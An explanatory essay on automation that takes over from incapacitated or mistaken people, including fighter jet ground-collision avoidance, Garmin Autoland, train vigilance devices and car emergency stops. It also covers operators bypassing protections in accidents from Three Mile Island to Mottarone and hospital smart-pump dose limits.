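Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article, describes a student who fainted in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from over three miles up to under 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Then the automation rolled the jet upright and made it climb. The instructor learned only from the recording that the student hadn't been flying.

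The design relies on the inference that a pilot who was able and paying attention would already have pulled up, and the system did not measure whether the student was conscious. So it also covers a conscious pilot who is diving without knowing it, though a pilot who is sure the jet is level could override the recovery.

The reliability of the inference depends on the timing. By the formula for dives, a jet diving at 60 degrees and 500 knots loses about 2,600 feet in a 5 g recovery. Each second spent rolling upright first adds another 730 feet. If the roll takes one second, the last chance to recover comes at about 3,300 feet, about 4.6 seconds before impact.

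*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that earlier designers had defined "too early" as a height above the ground, while the Auto GCAS team measured it in time. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions, pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold, and rated their anxiety at that moment. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The "nuisance budget" is the time between the point where a pull-up stops being a nuisance and the last possible moment for one. A system that acts within that time acts later than a competent pilot would, but still soon enough to avoid the ground.

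Time works better than height as a trigger. With a budget of 1.5 seconds, the aircraft would descend about 1,100 feet before the budget ran out in the 60-degree dive, but only 110 feet in a 5-degree dive at the same speed. A fixed trigger at 1,100 feet would interrupt ordinary low flying, and one at 110 feet would be far too late in the steep dive. A time-based trigger needs accurate data, because in the shallow dive the combined errors in the map, the position and the predicted path must fit within 110 feet.

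### Why avoiding collisions comes last

The designers ranked their requirements:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the jet depart from controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not impede. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation without interference.
3. Avoid collisions.

*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, from the FAA VAIL project, introduces an open-source version for other aircraft and gives two reasons for ranking collision avoidance last among the system's priorities. If the software can't verify which way up the aircraft is, a pull-up might fly it into the ground, so the system inhibits itself. And if the system keeps interfering, pilots will turn it off.

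Arithmetic supports the ranking. Suppose one version prevents 98 percent of these crashes, and a more cautious version, which does not intervene in doubtful cases, prevents 90 percent. If nuisance pull-ups lead pilots to switch off the first version for more than about 8 percent of their flying time, the cautious version saves more pilots, assuming the danger is spread evenly across all flying time.

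Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base, who said that avoiding false alarms mattered most to their trust in Auto GCAS. They also liked the chevrons and a manoeuvre that matched their training. Test pilots know a system much better than most of its users will, so the interviews are modest evidence about ordinary squadrons, where acceptance was harder to win. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from a society of air safety investigators, says that Auto GCAS "met fierce resistance from the pilot community".

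Lyons and colleagues also worry about too much trust. A pilot who expects a rescue may fly more aggressively, and the chevrons indicate how close to the ground the pilot can go. The interviews could not establish whether any pilot flies more aggressively for this reason.

### Counting the pilots saved

In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. At 95 percent confidence, this rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 560.

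The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, which the laboratory helped develop, with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Both pilot counts exceed the 10 lives the Air Force once expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life.

Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system, and officials disagree about some cases. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center credits the system with three saves in F-22s, while Lockheed Martin, following a different Defense Department office, counts one. In one disputed case in 2016, a pilot sinking at 9,400 feet a minute heard an alert 1,540 feet above the sea, about ten seconds before he would have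 hit it, and pulled up himself. It is also harder to be sure that an F-22 would have crashed, because its version of the system uses a minimum altitude that the pilot sets, which may be far above the ground.

The FAA VAIL project reports that F-16s fitted with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had no ground-collision crashes in more than eight years. Because such crashes had caused most F-16 pilot deaths, this record is better evidence that the system works than any list of pilots it is credited with saving.

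Other air forces are adopting the system. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that Taiwan pressed the US Air Force to speed up installation after a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026. New software for testing arrived in July. The US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. In December 2026 the Israeli newspaper Maariv reported a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for Israel's F-16s.

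### Autoland's first emergency

Auto GCAS flies for a few seconds, whereas Garmin's Emergency Autoland flies the rest of the trip. The Air Current, an aviation news site, traces Autoland to a 1999 accident in which a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure. The pilots didn't answer the radio for nearly four hours, and all six people on board died.

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with one button. It can also start by itself, for instance after a sustained automatic descent triggered by low cabin pressure. It picks an airport based on runway size, wind and rain, announces itself on the radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

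Automatic landing systems in airliners need double or triple sets of equipment. Garmin argued for a lower standard for Autoland because it would fly only when the alternative was probably a crash. The FAA largely agreed and certified it in 2020. Suppose, for illustration, that crews became incapacitated once in a million flying hours and Autoland failed in one landing in 1,000. The two would coincide once in a billion hours, the usual target for airliners. But if conscious crews also let Autoland land the aircraft once every 10,000 hours, failures would be about 100 times as frequent. Conscious pilots can step in, so safety would depend on how well they recognised a failure.

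On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 turboprop with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically. Autoland flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, broadcasting "pilot incapacitation" on the way, and landed safely. Ryan reports in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that these messages led to early accounts that wrongly said the pilots couldn't fly. Rescuers found nobody who needed treatment. Thurber (2025) reports in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* that the aircraft left for Oklahoma City the next day, flying at 11,000 feet.

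The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the crew had chosen to leave the system on. In a statement quoted in Casey and Casey's *He Says, She Says*, the company listed cloud, mountains, icing, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's system. It cited the pilots' emergency authority under Section 91.3 and said they were ready to take over.

The flight manual restricts Autoland to emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation, and pilots must normally obey the manual. Section 91.3 lets them deviate only as far as the emergency requires. Two pilots breathing oxygen could probably have flown the aircraft themselves, which counts against the crew's decision to leave Autoland on. But they hadn't started it, and cancelling it would have added to their workload while they were in cloud over mountains.

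Joe and Deanna Casey, who both train pilots, disagree about the crew's choice to leave the system on. Joe Casey has run thousands of pressure-loss exercises and finds that the pilots who cope best take hold of the controls first, while those who start with buttons often press the wrong ones. He doesn't count the flight as a save. Deanna Casey would probably have flown the aircraft herself, but she defends the crew's right to decide and expects future training to favour switching the system off.

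By Joe Casey's rough estimate, aircraft with Autoland had flown about 250,000 hours by then without another confirmed activation. The only confirmed automatic takeover in an emergency had involved a capable crew. One event proves little, but because incapacity is rare, automatic takeovers can be expected to often involve crews who are still able to fly. The sensors had detected the danger correctly, but the system wrongly treated the pilots as unable to act.

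### Answering for a landing that nobody flew

The Air Current expects that the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame if the landing had gone wrong, whether or not they had the information to supervise Autoland. They had authority over the system because they could cancel it, but their ability to supervise it was more doubtful. The manual doesn't mention that Autoland can't go around, so a pilot watching a bad approach might wait for it to do so. One of the pilots said on the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and they would have had to cancel Autoland to change that.

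Garmin had designed the system for passengers. Phil Straub, who heads its aviation division, said the company worried about frantic passengers doing things they shouldn't, so it kept them busy at a touchscreen away from the flight controls. Those restrictions suit a passenger, but they left a qualified crew to choose between full automation and none.

Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for all phases of flight, asked what information or capability a person must have before others can hold them accountable. With Autoland, the person would at least need to know its failure modes and that it cannot go around, and to have a working radio. The FAA opened an investigation and said changes to training and procedures might follow.

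### Descending before the crew passes out

At 35,000 feet, a person without extra oxygen can act sensibly for only 30 to 60 seconds. In August 2005 the crew of Helios Airways Flight 522, a Boeing 737, took off from Cyprus with the pressurisation control set to manual. They mistook the cabin-altitude horn for another warning that sounds the same, and soon passed out from lack of oxygen. The autopilot flew accurately for more than two hours, following the programmed route to Athens and circling there until the fuel ran out. All 121 people on board died.

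On Airbus's A350, the autopilot can begin an emergency descent if the crew doesn't respond to the cabin pressure warning. When some Gulfstream business jets lose cabin pressure above 40,000 feet with the autopilot on, they automatically turn 90 degrees left, to get clear of other traffic on the route, and descend to 15,000 feet.

When cabin pressure is low, an automatic descent does little harm if the pilots turn out to be conscious, because an alert crew would descend too. The software therefore needs to detect only the low pressure, not whether the pilots are conscious. The altitude at which it levels off is harder to choose. Everyone can breathe normally at 10,000 feet, but the mountains around Aspen reach above 14,000. The descent gives the pilots a chance to wake up but doesn't land the aircraft. If they don't wake up, the aircraft will crash, as Helios 522 did, unless something like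 Autoland takes over.

### The pedal at Waterfall

Railways have long tried to detect incapacity directly. On 31 January 2003, a Sydney commuter train left Waterfall station in New South Wales with 49 people on board. The driver apparently had a heart attack. The train kept accelerating, entered a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h, and overturned. The driver and six passengers died.

The driver had to hold a "deadman" pedal in a middle position, and either releasing it or pushing it right down would apply the emergency brakes. The designers evidently expected a collapsing driver to do one or the other. This driver weighed about 118 kg, and Peter McInerney's special commission of inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had probably kept the pedal where it was. The guard could also have stopped the train, but didn't.

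The pedal measured the force of a foot, which is a poor indicator of whether the driver was conscious. McInerney recommended at least two independent engineering defences against an incapacitated driver. A common one is a vigilance device, which prompts the driver at intervals and brakes the train if the driver does not respond. On some trains, any normal use of the controls resets the timer, so a busy driver gets fewer prompts.

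Frequent prompts annoy drivers, and a drowsy driver may answer them by reflex, but infrequent prompts mean the device takes longer to brake after a driver collapses. At 117 km/h, a train that brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 16 seconds and 390 metres to slow to 60 km/h. With a 60-second timer, a driver could collapse just after responding, 75 seconds before a curve with a 60 km/h limit, and the device would not slow the train enough in time. Automatic train protection, which McInerney also recommended, compares the train's speed with the limit ahead and brakes if necessary. Like Auto GCAS, it needs no information about the driver's condition.

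### Cars that stop by themselves

A car with Volkswagen's Emergency Assist sounds warnings and jolts the brakes if the driver stops steering. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows to a halt in its lane with the hazard lights flashing. Some Japanese coaches have an emergency stop button that the driver or a passenger can press. If a passenger presses it, the coach waits a few seconds before braking so that the driver can cancel.

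The UN regulation on automated lane keeping covers cars that drive themselves in some conditions. It normally requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins to stop. The car should then brake no harder than about 4 m/s². From 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres during a 10-second wait and 160 while it stops. The long wait is reasonable because the car is still steering and keeping its distance. A stationary car in a motorway lane is also a hazard, so an unnecessary stop is far more dangerous than an unnecessary descent in an airliner.

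### Delay, cancellation and command afterwards

| System | Trigger | Delay | How to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Recovery path reaches the terrain | As long as a recovery is still possible | Pilot's override |
| Autoland after pressure loss | Sustained emergency descent | The time spent descending | Disconnect the autopilot |
| A350 emergency descent | Cabin altitude warning and no response | Short | Crew takes over |
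| Deadman pedal | Foot leaves the middle position | Almost none | Reset after braking |
| Vigilance device | No response to a prompt | Up to a minute or so | Respond to the prompt |
| Car with automated lane keeping | No response to a takeover request | Usually at least 10 seconds | Driver takes over |

The longest delay that a designer can allow is

time until harm − time the machine needs to prevent it

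Automation that waits as long as it safely can before taking over gives a capable person the most chances to respond. The F-16's designers made its ground-collision system wait nearly that long because they can compute precisely both the time until impact and the time a recovery takes. Nobody can predict when an unconscious car driver will meet a stopped lorry, so a car should start to act earlier.

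How easy it should be to cancel the automation depends on what has disabled the person. An unconscious driver won't cancel anything, so the override can be as simple as touching the brake. A pilot short of oxygen may be confident and wrong, so a single button press is weak evidence of recovery. The designer could let the crew cancel an automatic descent at any time but restart it if the cabin pressure stays low and nobody acts.

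Returning control raises the same problem, because the pilot may still be confused. Auto GCAS hands back control within seconds, but it stays armed and can pull up again. Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* quotes NASA's Mark Skoog as saying that most of the pilots Auto GCAS saved didn't realise they hadn't been flying. This makes handovers smooth, but a pilot who doesn't know about a blackout may go straight back into another hard turn, so the jet should announce what it has done.

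Autoland stays in control until somebody cancels it, but the pilot remains legally responsible throughout. A button for pilots to confirm they are conscious would remove much of this difficulty. Autoland could then keep flying, stop broadcasting that the pilots are incapacitated, and give them back the radio and the choice of airport.

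## Controlling when operators may switch protection off

The King Air's crew could cancel Autoland with a button. Operators of power stations, trains and oil platforms can often go further and stop a protective system from acting at all. They do so in three situations, which accident reports tend not to distinguish. An operator may interrupt a protective action because it looks wrong. A company may isolate a broken system so that the train or plant can keep running. Or a crew may habitually leave a working protection off because it gets in the way.

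These situations leave different amounts of time to think. A person stopping a protective action in progress has minutes at most to decide, and may be right to stop it. A company with a broken device can usually ask someone before it continues operating. When switching protection off has become a habit, nobody makes a fresh decision each time, so nobody weighs the risk.

### Why the operators cut the cooling at Three Mile Island

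At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up, its pressure rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down, all as designed. The valve should have closed again 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, letting cooling water escape.

Two minutes in, emergency pumps started automatically and delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute. A few minutes later, an operator shut one pump down and cut the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute.

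He was watching the water level rise in the pressuriser, a tank where a cushion of steam above the water keeps the rest of the system under pressure. The operators had learned never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because without the steam cushion the pressure is hard to control and a surge can damage the plant. The rising level seemed to show that there was too much water.

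In fact there was too little. The pressure had fallen so far that water in the reactor was boiling, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressuriser. Several other things hid this:

- The control room displayed the reactor's pressure and temperature, but nothing showed that the combination meant boiling.
- The light for the relief valve indicated only that the power holding it open had gone off, not that the valve had closed.
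- One procedure gave 200°F in the valve's drain pipe as a sign that the valve was open. The pipe usually ran at about 198°F because of a small leak, so the crew put the high reading down to leftover heat. It reached 285°F.
- More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and the operators couldn't suppress the unimportant ones.

Nobody had trained the operators for this combination either. In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with the same make of reactor, had interfered with the same pumps for the same reason. An engineer at the manufacturer pointed out the danger in a memo 13 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, but no new instructions reached the plant.

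In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of its water, through the stuck valve and a line that the operators were using to drain it. That is an average of

32,000 / 100 = 320 gallons a minute

The emergency pumps could have supplied three times as much. If the operators had left them running, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. The operators' action was therefore decisive, and it contributed more to the damage than any other act in this section. By the earlier check, they had full authority over the pumps but too little ability, mostly because of what they had been taught and shown.

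Woods and colleagues trace much of the later interest in "human error" to this accident, and argue that an investigation should start from an operator's mistake rather than end with it. After the accident, that approach led American regulators to a better rule, under which operators may not cut back the emergency pumps until the water is at least 50°F below its boiling point. Operators can still stop the pumps, but they must first check how far the water is below boiling.

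### The first half hour

Nuclear designers also try to make operator action unnecessary just after a fault. Western Europe's nuclear regulators share a reference standard under which operators should not need to act in the first 30 minutes, and designers must justify any exception. Designers of many older American boiling-water reactors assumed 10 minutes without operator action. The passive cooling of Westinghouse's AP1000, a newer design, needs no operator action for 72 hours after the accidents it is designed for.

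These figures limit what a safety case may count on. They don't stop operators from intervening sooner, so a 30-minute rule wouldn't by itself have changed anything at Three Mile Island, where the pumps started automatically and an operator turned them down. Preventing early intervention requires an interlock, which would also block an operator who had correctly recognised a false start. For emergency cooling, the interlock is usually worth that drawback, because too much water for half an hour is a much smaller problem than too little.

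### What INSAG-7 changed about Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine that was running down could briefly power cooling pumps. A power surge destroyed the reactor. That August, Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had repeatedly broken rules, and the advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) based its first report, INSAG-1, on their account. According to a summary of that account in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, only flagrant violations could have turned the design's drawbacks into a disaster.

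The same group revised its view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, which re-examined three protections that the operators had supposedly disabled.

| Protection | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Blocking it broke the rules | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which the crew had; no effect on the accident |
| Automatic shutdown when both turbines stop | "This trip would have saved the reactor" | Procedures required blocking it at low power; the shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor a little earlier |
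| Automatic shutdown on low water in the steam drums | Disabled | A second trip at a lower level still worked; no effect on the accident |

INSAG-7 contradicts itself on the steam drums, the tanks that separate steam from water. One passage describes a technical breach because the operators hadn't reset the trip level, while another concludes that they didn't disable the protection. The difference doesn't affect the verdict. The timeline in Nuclear Engineering International suggests that blocking the turbine trip probably only delayed the accident by 39 seconds.

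The emergency shutdown, which nobody had disabled, was probably the protection that did the most harm. Each control rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel and briefly increased the reaction there. The rods needed 18 seconds to insert fully. Nearly all of them were withdrawn and the reactor was already unstable, so pressing the shutdown button may have been the decisive step. Engineers had discovered the effect in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant in Lithuania, and the chief designer had told other plants that he would correct it, but he did not.

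The operators had broken one rule that mattered by letting the equivalent number of rods in the core fall below the minimum of 15. They thought the limit was there to keep the power evenly spread and didn't know that it also affected the shutdown. They probably didn't know the current figure either, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes each time and had become unreliable during the test.

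The IAEA group still called some of the operators' actions "most ill judged", above all their decision to run the test at 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700 and to change the procedure on the spot. It also objected to how the crew had used their permission to block the emergency cooling. The test needed the cooling blocked only briefly, but the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours with it blocked. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, went to prison over the accident. He complained in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995 that even the revised report was wrong about the state of the cooling water. He had an obvious interest in the report's findings, though the earlier revisions had mostly favored him.

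The three famous bypasses at Chernobyl contributed almost nothing to the disaster, and two of them were within the rules. Chernobyl is a better example of a plant where bypassing was easy than of operators causing a disaster by switching off safety systems, although people still often describe it as the latter. Operators could disable some systems by connecting a jumper wire between two terminals.

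### Trains that ran without their warnings

British trains have had the Automatic Warning System (AWS) for decades. It sounds a horn in the cab when the train approaches a signal at caution or danger, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't press a button within a few seconds.

On 19 September 1997, an express from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The driver had passed two caution signals without reacting. Staff had isolated the train's Automatic Warning System after it developed a fault. Automatic Train Protection, a more capable system that could have stopped the train by itself, was on board but not in operation.

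A faulty AWS can hold the brakes on, so isolating the broken warning device was not reckless in itself. The mistake was to keep running an express at up to 125 mph with one person in the cab and nothing to replace the warnings. AWS would have sounded at both caution signals, which would probably have been enough to make the driver brake, although a distracted driver can press the button and carry on. The Irish Times' *Rail system and driver both blamed* reports that the official inquiry called the driver's "unexplained inattention" the primary cause. The inquiry ranked the failures of the train company and of Railtrack, which owned the track, "equally in their potency".

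At Wootton Bassett the crew defeated a system that was working. On 7 March 2015 a steam locomotive called Tangmere was pulling 13 coaches towards this junction in Wiltshire. Besides AWS it had the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. RAIB's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), from Britain's rail accident investigators, reconstructs what happened, in seconds from the first warning:

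- **0:** The horn sounded for a temporary speed limit. The train was doing 59 mph.
- **4.1:** The driver pressed the button, 1.4 seconds too late, and the brakes came on. The rules required him to stop and call the signaller. Instead he indicated the problem to the fireman, who crossed the cab to open a valve that cancels the braking.
- **About 10:** The horn sounded again, this time for a signal at caution. The driver pressed the button within half a second. He didn't realise that this was a second warning, and believed he had received only one, for the speed limit.
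- **About 15:** The valve took effect, and the train passed the caution signal without the driver seeing it.

The next signal was red. TPWS detected that the train was going too fast, at 53 mph against a limit of 45, and tried to apply the brakes, but the open valve cancelled its commands as well. The driver saw the red signal when he was about 220 metres from it. The train needed about 770 metres to stop, so it stopped 550 metres past the signal, across the junction. Another passenger train had gone through the junction 44 seconds before Tangmere passed the red signal.

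The investigators could work out what the bypass had cost. TPWS had called for the brakes about 350 metres before the signal, so a working system would have stopped the train at

770 − 350 = 420 metres past the signal

The line that the other train had used joins at about 470 metres. A working TPWS would have stopped Tangmere about 50 metres short of that point, which would have removed the danger of a collision with that train, but it would not have kept Tangmere from passing the red signal. A train whose brakes only just met the standard could have reached the other line even with TPWS working. The bypass may also have contributed earlier, because the activity around the valve probably distracted the driver from the caution signal.

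The driver knew the rule and had answered questions on it correctly in his last test. But a steam train takes a long time to get moving again, and he didn't want to delay others. RAIB concluded that the practice had almost certainly become accepted among some crews on this locomotive. There had already been two brake demands in the depot that day, under another driver, and somebody had opened the valve each time.

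On 24 July 2013, a Spanish high-speed train entered a curve near Santiago de Compostela at 179 km/h. The limit was 80, so the sideways force was about five times what it would have been at the limit:

(179 / 80)² ≈ 5

The train derailed, killing 79 people. The driver, whom prosecutors later charged, had been on the phone to the conductor and had lost track of where he was. The operator, Renfe, had disconnected the onboard part of the European Train Control System the year before, with the track company's approval, because it was unreliable on these trains. The older system that remained enforced signals but not the speed limit on that curve.

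It is less clear how much this bypass contributed. The track equipment for the European system ended a few kilometres before the curve, so a working onboard unit would not have enforced the 80 km/h limit. It would probably have asked the driver to acknowledge the change to the older system, which might have reminded him where he was. The track company left a larger gap by fitting nothing to slow a train from about 200 km/h to 80, and it added such equipment within weeks after the crash.

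### Fire pumps and alarms offshore

The Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded on 6 July 1988, and 167 people died. Its fire pumps normally started automatically, but the crew had switched them to manual because divers were in the water and the intakes could have sucked one in. The platform's practice was to do this whenever anyone was diving, even far from the intakes. A 1983 audit had recommended keeping the pumps on automatic unless divers were working close by.

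After the first explosion, people tried to reach the pumps to start them by hand, but smoke and fire stopped them. Water might have cooled the pipework and slowed the oil fire, which after about 20 minutes burst a large gas pipeline and made the disaster far worse. But the explosion may have damaged the water system, and many nozzles were prone to blockage. The manual setting didn't cause the explosion, but it removed a chance of limiting the fire. Nobody can say whether the pumps would have saved the platform.

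On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, the crew had set the general alarm to "inhibited". Gas detectors still alerted the bridge, but a person had to sound the alarm for the whole rig. The rig's chief electronics technician testified that managers didn't want false alarms waking people at night. Its owner, Transocean, defended the arrangement as a way to stop one of hundreds of local sensors from setting off the general alarm. On 20 April 2010, gas from the well reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people.

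The inhibited alarm had nothing to do with the blowout. Only about two minutes passed between the first gas alarms and the first explosion, and the bridge didn't sound the general alarm until after the explosion. Two minutes' warning might have allowed some people to move away from the most dangerous areas. The drill floor crew already knew they had lost control of the well, so they would have learned little from an alarm.

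### The Mottarone cable car

On 23 May 2021, the cable hauling a cabin up Mount Mottarone in northern Italy snapped near the top station. An emergency brake should have gripped the supporting cable, but staff had wedged it open with a fork-shaped metal clamp because the brake kept engaging when nothing was wrong and interrupting service. The cabin ran back down the line and fell, killing 14 of the 15 people inside.

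Of all these bypasses, this one has the most direct link to the deaths, because the brake existed for the event that occurred, a broken haul cable. The staff may have reasoned, correctly, that haul cables almost never break, but the brake is useful only when one does.

### Working rules for a bypass

Forbidding every bypass wouldn't work. Engineers have to test emergency systems, another locomotive may have to haul a dead one, and Piper Alpha's divers were in real danger. The cases support five rules for the bypasses that are allowed.

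**Someone outside the pressure of the moment should authorise switching protection off.** After Chernobyl, Soviet plants introduced a two-key system for bypassing the emergency protection and an operating limit meant to prevent bypassing it at power. But a second person helps only if they are free to refuse. The bypass at Wootton Bassett also took two people, a driver and a fireman who wanted the same thing. The railway's rule was better because it required the driver to contact a signaller, who had no reason to care whether the steam train was late.

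**The permission should expire.** Suppose a protective system fails on one demand in 100 when it is switched on. If operators bypass it for b hours a year, the chance that it is missing when needed is roughly

0.01 + b / 8,760

If a protection system fails 1% of the times it is needed, bypassing it for a total of 88 hours a year doubles its chance of failure, and bypassing it for a week nearly triples it. A fire pump left on manual for 12 hours of every day will not start automatically in about half of all fires, however reliable it is. American reactors typically have 72 hours to repair one of their two emergency cooling trains before they must start shutting down. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, also requires a limit on how long a plant may run with a bypass. The chief engineer's approval of the Chernobyl test should have lapsed when the test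 was postponed.

**Everyone who relies on the protection should be able to see that it is off.** On Tangmere, opening the valve left the AWS and TPWS displays looking normal. The only sign was the state of a plastic seal on the valve. An examiner said he had fitted one before the trip, but both firemen said the valve had no seal when they opened it. The driver of the outward train said he didn't look at such things. The data recorder's channel for the valve was also out of order. A light in the cab would have helped, but a message to the signaller would have helped more, because the crew already knew the protection was off.

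**Another safeguard should replace the protection while it is off.** At Southall, a second person in the cab or a lower speed would have been enough. The substitute mustn't depend on conditions that the accident will remove. On Piper Alpha it did, because the plan required someone to walk to the pumps. West Coast Railways, which ran Tangmere, had stopped putting an inspector in the cab on every steam trip because it considered its drivers experienced. Another steam operator had kept the practice, partly to help drivers spot signals.

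**Whoever approves the bypass should also order the repair.** On Tangmere, the horn was hard to hear over the engine, and the orange warning light could blend in with the glow of the firebox. When drivers missed a warning, the brakes came on, so crews got into the habit of opening the valve. The driver had passed his rules test, so more testing would have done little to stop this. A louder horn would have removed much of the reason for the habit.

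Audits can find such habits by counting bypasses for each device, because a device that crews bypass every week is either faulty or badly designed. Tangmere's crews opened the valve three times in one day. Follow-up after an accident can be less thorough than it sounds. RAIB (2019) lists one of its Wootton Bassett recommendations, a review of the risks of running steam trains, as implemented. RAIB based this entry on the rail regulator's account of what RSSB, the industry safety body responsible for the review, reported about its own work.

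## Setting dose limits and alerts in hospitals

Hospital safety software checks the doses and drug combinations that doctors and nurses enter. Its designers meant staff to be able to override it, and staff do so far more often than three times a day, which was a sign of a bad habit when it happened with a bypass on the steam locomotive Tangmere. Somebody has to decide which entries the software should question and which it should block.

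### How a pump checks a dose

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A "smart" pump also stores a drug library, which lists the hospital's drugs with their concentrations and dose limits. Nearly 90 percent of American hospitals had smart pumps in 2018.

Suppose a pump's drug library lists morphine at 1 milligram per millilitre, with a soft limit of 5 milligrams an hour and a hard limit of 15 (illustrative figures). The nurse selects morphine and enters a dose, and the pump divides the dose by the concentration to get a flow rate.

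- **2 milligrams an hour:** The dose is inside the range, so the pump starts at 2 millilitres an hour.
- **8 milligrams an hour:** The pump sounds an alert. The dose may be right for a cancer patient who has taken opioids for years, so the nurse can confirm it and start the infusion.
- **20 milligrams an hour:** The nurse meant 2.0 and missed the decimal point. The pump won't start until the nurse enters a lower dose.

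The same slip on a dose of 1 milligram would produce 10, which is under the hard limit. The nurse would get only the soft alert and might confirm it out of habit. A hard limit stops a tenfold error only when the intended dose is more than a tenth of the limit, which here is 1.5 milligrams. Lowering the limit to 9 would catch the slip from 1 to 10, but it would also block the correct dose for a patient who needs 12.

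The pump can't detect what is in the bag. If the bag holds morphine at 5 milligrams per millilitre and the nurse selects the entry for 1 milligram per millilitre, the patient gets five times the displayed dose and no alert sounds.

### Going round the library

Nurses can bypass the drug library by running the pump in basic mode, in which they enter a flow rate without naming a drug, so the pump has no dose limits to apply. A hard limit on a pump is weaker than the one on an A320, because a nurse blocked by the pump's limit can switch to basic mode and continue.

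*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent count, covering 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. About 4 percent ran in basic mode, but the share was 27 percent in the worst set of records.

*The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) describes a hospital where pharmacists and nurses in six intensive care units could see at once which infusions were outside the drug library. Those units used the library every time, while other departments avoided it 34 percent of the time. The hospital also changed some limits that had proved too strict.

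Getting staff to use the drug library more may not improve its alerts. Souza and colleagues compared hospitals that used it for at least 95 percent of infusions with hospitals that used it less, and found no significant difference in how often alerts sounded or how often staff overrode them.

### How often staff override

In the same data, the pumps produced one alert for every three infusions. Staff overrode 93 percent of the soft-limit alerts and 98 percent of the alerts that sound when someone changes the rate by more than a set percentage in one step, which nurses often do on purpose. The data are from 2014 to 2020 and cover one make of pump. The researchers all worked for a manufacturer, Baxter.

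Souza and colleagues attribute 68 percent of "good catches" to hard limits, but they counted every hard-limit alert as a catch, so the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked doses were dangerous. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* gives better evidence, though on a small scale. Over three years, staff tried to exceed a hard maximum 160 times. The researchers reviewed 20 of these attempts and judged 15 to be real discrepancies. The other five probably came from nurses running the pump fast to fill the tubing. Staff had programmed fentanyl, insulin and morphine, among other drugs, at 5 to 24 times the maximum. They overrode 79 percent of the alerts for a soft maximum.

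Doctors see similar alerts when they prescribe. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the American government's health-care research agency, reports that doctors overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts, depending on the study. Reviewers judged between 29 and 100 percent of these overrides appropriate, and the type of alert made a large difference:

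| Alert about | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 63 to 100 percent |
| Dose | 44 to 89 percent |
| Kidney function | 27 to 88 percent |
| Two drugs that interact | 0 to 95 percent |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 14 to 57 percent |

A doctor who overrides an alert and prescribes the drug may still follow the alert's advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 percent) or adjust the dose as recommended (27 percent).

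### Why the override rate says little by itself

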